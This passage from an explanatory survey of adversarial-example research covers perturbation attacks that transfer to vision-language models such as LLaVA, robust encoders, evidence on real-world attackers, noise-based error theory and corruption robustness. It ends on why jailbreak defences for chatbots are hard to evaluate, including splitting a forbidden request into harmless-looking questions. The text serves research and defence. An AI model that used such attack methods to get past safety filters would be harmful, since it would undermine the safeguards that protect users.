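The search can then no longer use the details of a single photograph, for example by strengthening edges that look a little like a sheep's back.

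In a related approach, AnyAttack trains a network that turns a target picture into a perturbation, which the attacker can add to any photograph without a new search. Its success rate on commercial models is low. Sharing a perturbation across photographs may greatly reduce success, but AnyAttack also uses different surrogates and compares only their final layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. Newer techniques such as crops and late layers might improve shared perturbations as well.

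### Encoders trained to resist

If the weakness lies mainly in the encoder, a developer could replace it with an adversarially trained one. FARE is trained to keep its vectors close to those of the original CLIP, so the developer can put it into a finished model without retraining the rest. AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size as CLIP's, was adversarially trained on captioned pictures from the web. It does not need to match CLIP's vectors, but LLaVA has to be trained with it from the start.

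Malik and colleagues compared these encoders in LLaVA. The table shows average CIDEr scores for captions and average accuracy on questions. The stronger attack tries several correct answers in turn and repeats the search on pictures that resisted:

| Vision encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, Auto-PGD at 8/255 | Captions, stronger attack at 8/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, stronger attack at 8/255 |
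|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE is much better than CLIP under attack, but the stronger attack cuts its caption score to a third of what it is under plain Auto-PGD. FARE also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Accuracy fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 31.0% on questions that require reading text in a picture, and the score fell from 86.4 to 77.1 on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't there. AdvXLCLIP-L, which doesn't have to stay close to CLIP, avoided most of these losses, with scores of 39.0% and 83.4.

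Malik and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training on pictures with captions. An encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone had a caption score of 7.3 under the stronger attack, worse than FARE. But that encoder was also smaller and was trained on far fewer pictures, so the captions may not explain the whole difference.

Adversarial training of the language model and connecting network can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced it almost to zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the training helped slightly, but only if the encoder stayed fixed. Training the encoder too lowered the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

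Adding random noise to each picture before encoding it takes far less computation. With this defence, the standard LLaVA performed about as well under attack as the robust encoders did, even when the attack averaged its gradient over many samples of noise. Malik and colleagues caution that the noise does not protect against a white-box attacker who adapts fully to the defence.

All these attacks used LLaVA's own weights. To test transfer, Malik and colleagues computed perturbations on five other vision encoders with a budget of 16/255 and had GPT-4 check whether LLaVA's description named the main object. On 100 pictures, LLaVA's accuracy was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with AdvXLCLIP-type encoders than with the next best robust encoder. Robust encoders therefore help against transferred attacks too, at least when the perturbations are computed on ordinary encoders.

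An attacker could also use robust encoders as surrogates. In the transfer test between versions of LLaVA, perturbations computed on the two AdvXL encoders lowered every other version's caption score by 10% to 18%, without using crops or multiple surrogates. Nie and colleagues did not test O-Attack with or against robust encoders, so it isn't known how well it would still work on commercial models if their developers adopted such encoders.

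## Do worst-case failures say anything about ordinary use?

A deliberate search can find failures that chance would almost never produce. In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, random changes of ±ε would shift the output as far as the attack does only if all 3,072 signs matched the attack's, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹²⁵. Somebody could still compute such an input on purpose, but attackers may not bother, because people who want to fool a classifier seldom need to keep their changes invisible.

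### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the claim that research on small perturbations makes systems more secure. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method, was one of them. They sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

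| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |
| Anything with a certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything that looks genuine | Disguising a face to get past a camera and security guards |
| A given picture or video, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
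| A given picture, changed so that nobody can tell | No compelling example |

Well over fifty papers on defences had nevertheless used rules closest to those in the last row. These papers only occasionally gave a real-world example, perhaps most often an attacker who alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, that attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works in any light, from any angle and without knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misreads ordinary signs more often is therefore not obviously an improvement.

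AI photo editors have since led to a case close to the missing example. Someone who immunizes a photograph against these editors wants the published picture to look unchanged but can accept some visible marks, so even then the limit on visible changes isn't strict.

Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that claims to improve security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a different reason to study perturbations, one that doesn't depend on whether real attackers exist. Even when a model beats people on ordinary inputs, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing, which suggests that the model makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

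### What attackers have been caught doing

People use images to fool classifiers outside research, but the documented cases look nothing like the output of PGD. Spammers design pictures from scratch to get their advertisements past filters. Pirates crop a film, record it from a television screen or hide it inside a 360-degree video, and their viewers tolerate the result.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that such simple tactics are the norm. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in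 its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a few of the others and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

This sample may understate the use of stronger attacks. The company's experts review pages on which the detector is unsure, but a successful gradient attack could make the detector confident that a phishing page is harmless, so that page would not be among the 9,000.

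A 2021 contest shows why attackers might not bother with gradients. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the hours people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three of them gave a cost in money.

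Many deployed systems also consist of more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many queries. The system also responds with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped.

Changes that take little effort can still work to some extent. In *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), realistic changes to phishing pages lowered detectors' performance by 3% to 10%, although some detectors withstood the most realistic changes. A phishing page also has to deceive its victim, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ask whether pages that fool a detector still fool people. That requirement limits the attacker, but the page only has to look genuine, not stay within 8/255 of an earlier page.

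Attackers could be using gradient attacks even though none are known, because a nearly invisible perturbation leaves little for a victim to notice and report. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites their finding that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks.

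Gradient attacks may also approximate attacks that don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that a real attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Square Attack works this way and did slightly better than the gradient attacks on Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier. But it may use 5,000 queries per image, and the first layers of a system like Facebook's could block those queries.

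### From random noise to the nearest error

A model's adversarial examples may be related to the mistakes it makes by chance when nobody is attacking it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects the two through the share of noisy pictures that a network gets wrong.

Take a correctly classified CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and add independent random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to each value. Suppose that the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary then matters. In any single direction, the noise moves the picture by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a normally distributed amount exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The boundary must therefore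 be 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 away. In general, for an error rate μ,

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where d is the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For μ = 0.01, it is −2.33.

The noise as a whole is much longer. Its typical length is

0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5

or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Almost all of this length runs parallel to the boundary, where it has no effect, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the one direction that matters. With only three inputs, typical noise would have a length of 0.17 and the nearest error would be farther away than that. The surprising closeness of adversarial examples thus comes from the number of inputs.

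Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a poodle is 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error with another label 0.024 away, so the error rate for one wrong label can't be used to determine how close errors with other labels are.

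This is a good reply to the claim that a search only finds freak cases. If the boundary is roughly flat, the adversarial example and the errors under noise belong to the same large region of mistakes, and the adversarial example is the part nearest to the original picture. A developer who wants to remove it has to remove nearly all the errors under noise too. Increasing the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.5 would require cutting the error rate at this noise level from one in 100 to about one in 3.5 million. That is hard to do. Ford and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained on pictures with added noise of standard deviation 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

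The same formula also limits what an adversarial example implies about ordinary use. An adversarial example at a distance of 0.23 implies frequent errors on very noisy pictures but practically none on slightly noisy ones. Noise of 0.1, about 25 colour steps out of 255, makes a picture visibly grainy. With noise of 0.02, or about 5 steps, the same error is more than 11 standard deviations away, and fewer than one noisy copy in 10³⁰ would reach it.

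Noise also provides a simple check on a defence, which its designers can run without writing an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had only disabled the gradient, including colour rounding and random resizing, and none of them improved accuracy on noisy pictures.

### When the calculation fails

The formula can fail badly if the boundary isn't flat. Suppose a network misclassifies a picture whenever the added noise is longer than 5.7, whatever its direction. About 1% of the noisy copies are still misclassified, as before, but the nearest error is 5.7 away from the original picture instead of 0.23.

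The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still guarantees that if at least 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. In the shell example, a typical noisy copy has a length of 5.5 and is less than 0.2 from the shell. The guarantee doesn't cover the original picture, for which the evidence linking noise to adversarial examples is experimental.

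The inputs that a network gets wrong can also form a thin spike that comes very close to the picture. Random noise would almost never hit the spike, but a search could find it. A low error rate in noise therefore doesn't prove that a network is robust.

Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier also shows that a network can resist worst-case changes of one kind and still be more fragile than an ordinary network to random noise. It resists small ℓ∞ changes because its filters discard pixels darker than a threshold. In random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it classified 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise corrupted about a fifth of the pixels, it classified 27.5% correctly and the ordinary network 81.4%.

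### Blur, fog and contrast

Adversarial training would matter more for ordinary use if it also helped with changes that happen without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of test pictures with common kinds of damage at five levels of severity. They compared an ordinary network, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network and a network trained on pictures with random noise. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels:

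| Change to the picture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, except Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

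Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 4.6 points, but its effect ranged from gains of more than 20 points to losses of more than 15, depending on the type of damage. It helped most where the damage disturbs fine detail. It made almost no difference for snow (82.6%, against 83.3% for the ordinary network) and lowered accuracy for fog and altered contrast. Training with noise produced about the same average gain without any search for adversarial examples.

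The PGD-trained network was already about eight points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered photographs, so the fog and contrast changes explain only part of each gap. In the lightest fog, the gap was still about eight points (86.8% compared with 94.9%). It grew to 32 points in the heaviest fog (44.2% compared with 76.6%) and 30 points at the most severe change of contrast (55.3% compared with 85.7%). One plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint differences, and fog makes the outlines of objects faint.

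These results come from one early robust network and very small images. Ford and colleagues could not repeat the comparison on ImageNet, because nobody had released a robust network for it at the time. Training an ImageNet network with noise had a similarly mixed effect, raising average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% but lowering accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

That network also failed without an attacker, in a way an ordinary user could encounter. It classified 57% of the noisiest pictures correctly, but only 10% after they were compressed as JPEG files, a change people can hardly see.

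The collection contains no new viewpoints, and there is little reason to expect training within a small pixel budget to help with them. Even moving a picture sideways by one pixel, which most people wouldn't notice, is usually a large change under any of the standard norms. At a sharp edge between black and white, it changes some values by the full 255 steps. The closest test in the same experiments used randomly warped handwritten digits. The PGD-trained network got 93.2% of them right and the ordinary one 89.5%, but warping a flat digit is a far simpler change than showing an object from behind.

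### Failure regions in image generators

For image generators, Liu and colleagues could compare deliberate search with ordinary use directly. SAGE finds starting noise for which the requested object is missing from the picture. They estimated the size of the regions that contain such noise, on a normalized scale, and compared it with how often the object was missing when they drew the noise at random:

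| Generator | Size of failure region | Failures with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.024 | 2.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.037 | 9.2% |
| GLIDE | 0.060 | 50.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the size of the region indicates how stable a model is. The three models do rank in the same order by region size and by failure rate, but that would happen one time in six even if the two measures were unrelated. The models also differ in overall quality, so almost any sensible measure of quality could have ranked them this way. GLIDE's region is 2.5 times as large as Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but its failure rate is almost 19 times as high, so one figure can't be calculated from the other.

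The random failure rates also cover only five kinds of object, all among those that SAGE had shown to be especially fragile. A better test would measure the region for hundreds of objects in a single generator, including objects that are hard to remove with SAGE, and check whether the generator fails more often on objects with larger regions. Using a single generator would rule out differences between generators as the explanation.

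### Are the problems becoming harder to study?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that researchers were studying a precise problem that few attackers care about. Research has since moved towards language models and more realistic attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

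An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is within the budget. But an attacker who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot may type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Gradients are of limited use in attacking language models because words can't change in small steps, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated searches do. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on a classifier.

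Evaluations often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that this can favour a defence that works like the judge. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the judge detects 80 of them. A filter that blocks the same 80 gets a perfect score, although 20 harmful answers still reach the user. Developers also change closed models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

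Concept erasure has the same difficulty. It is clear what it means to remove the influence of one training picture, but less clear what it means to remove a concept such as "church", which appears in many pictures.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several opposing views. One is that the problems only seem harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Another is that a chatbot's task is simpler than a classifier's, since the chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that people can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. A third is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

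They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. Work with a scientific aim should use small, well-defined problems, as research on limited pixel changes did. O-Attack still limits pixel changes, but its success rate for descriptions depends on another model's ratings, so its moderation test is easier to interpret than its description test.
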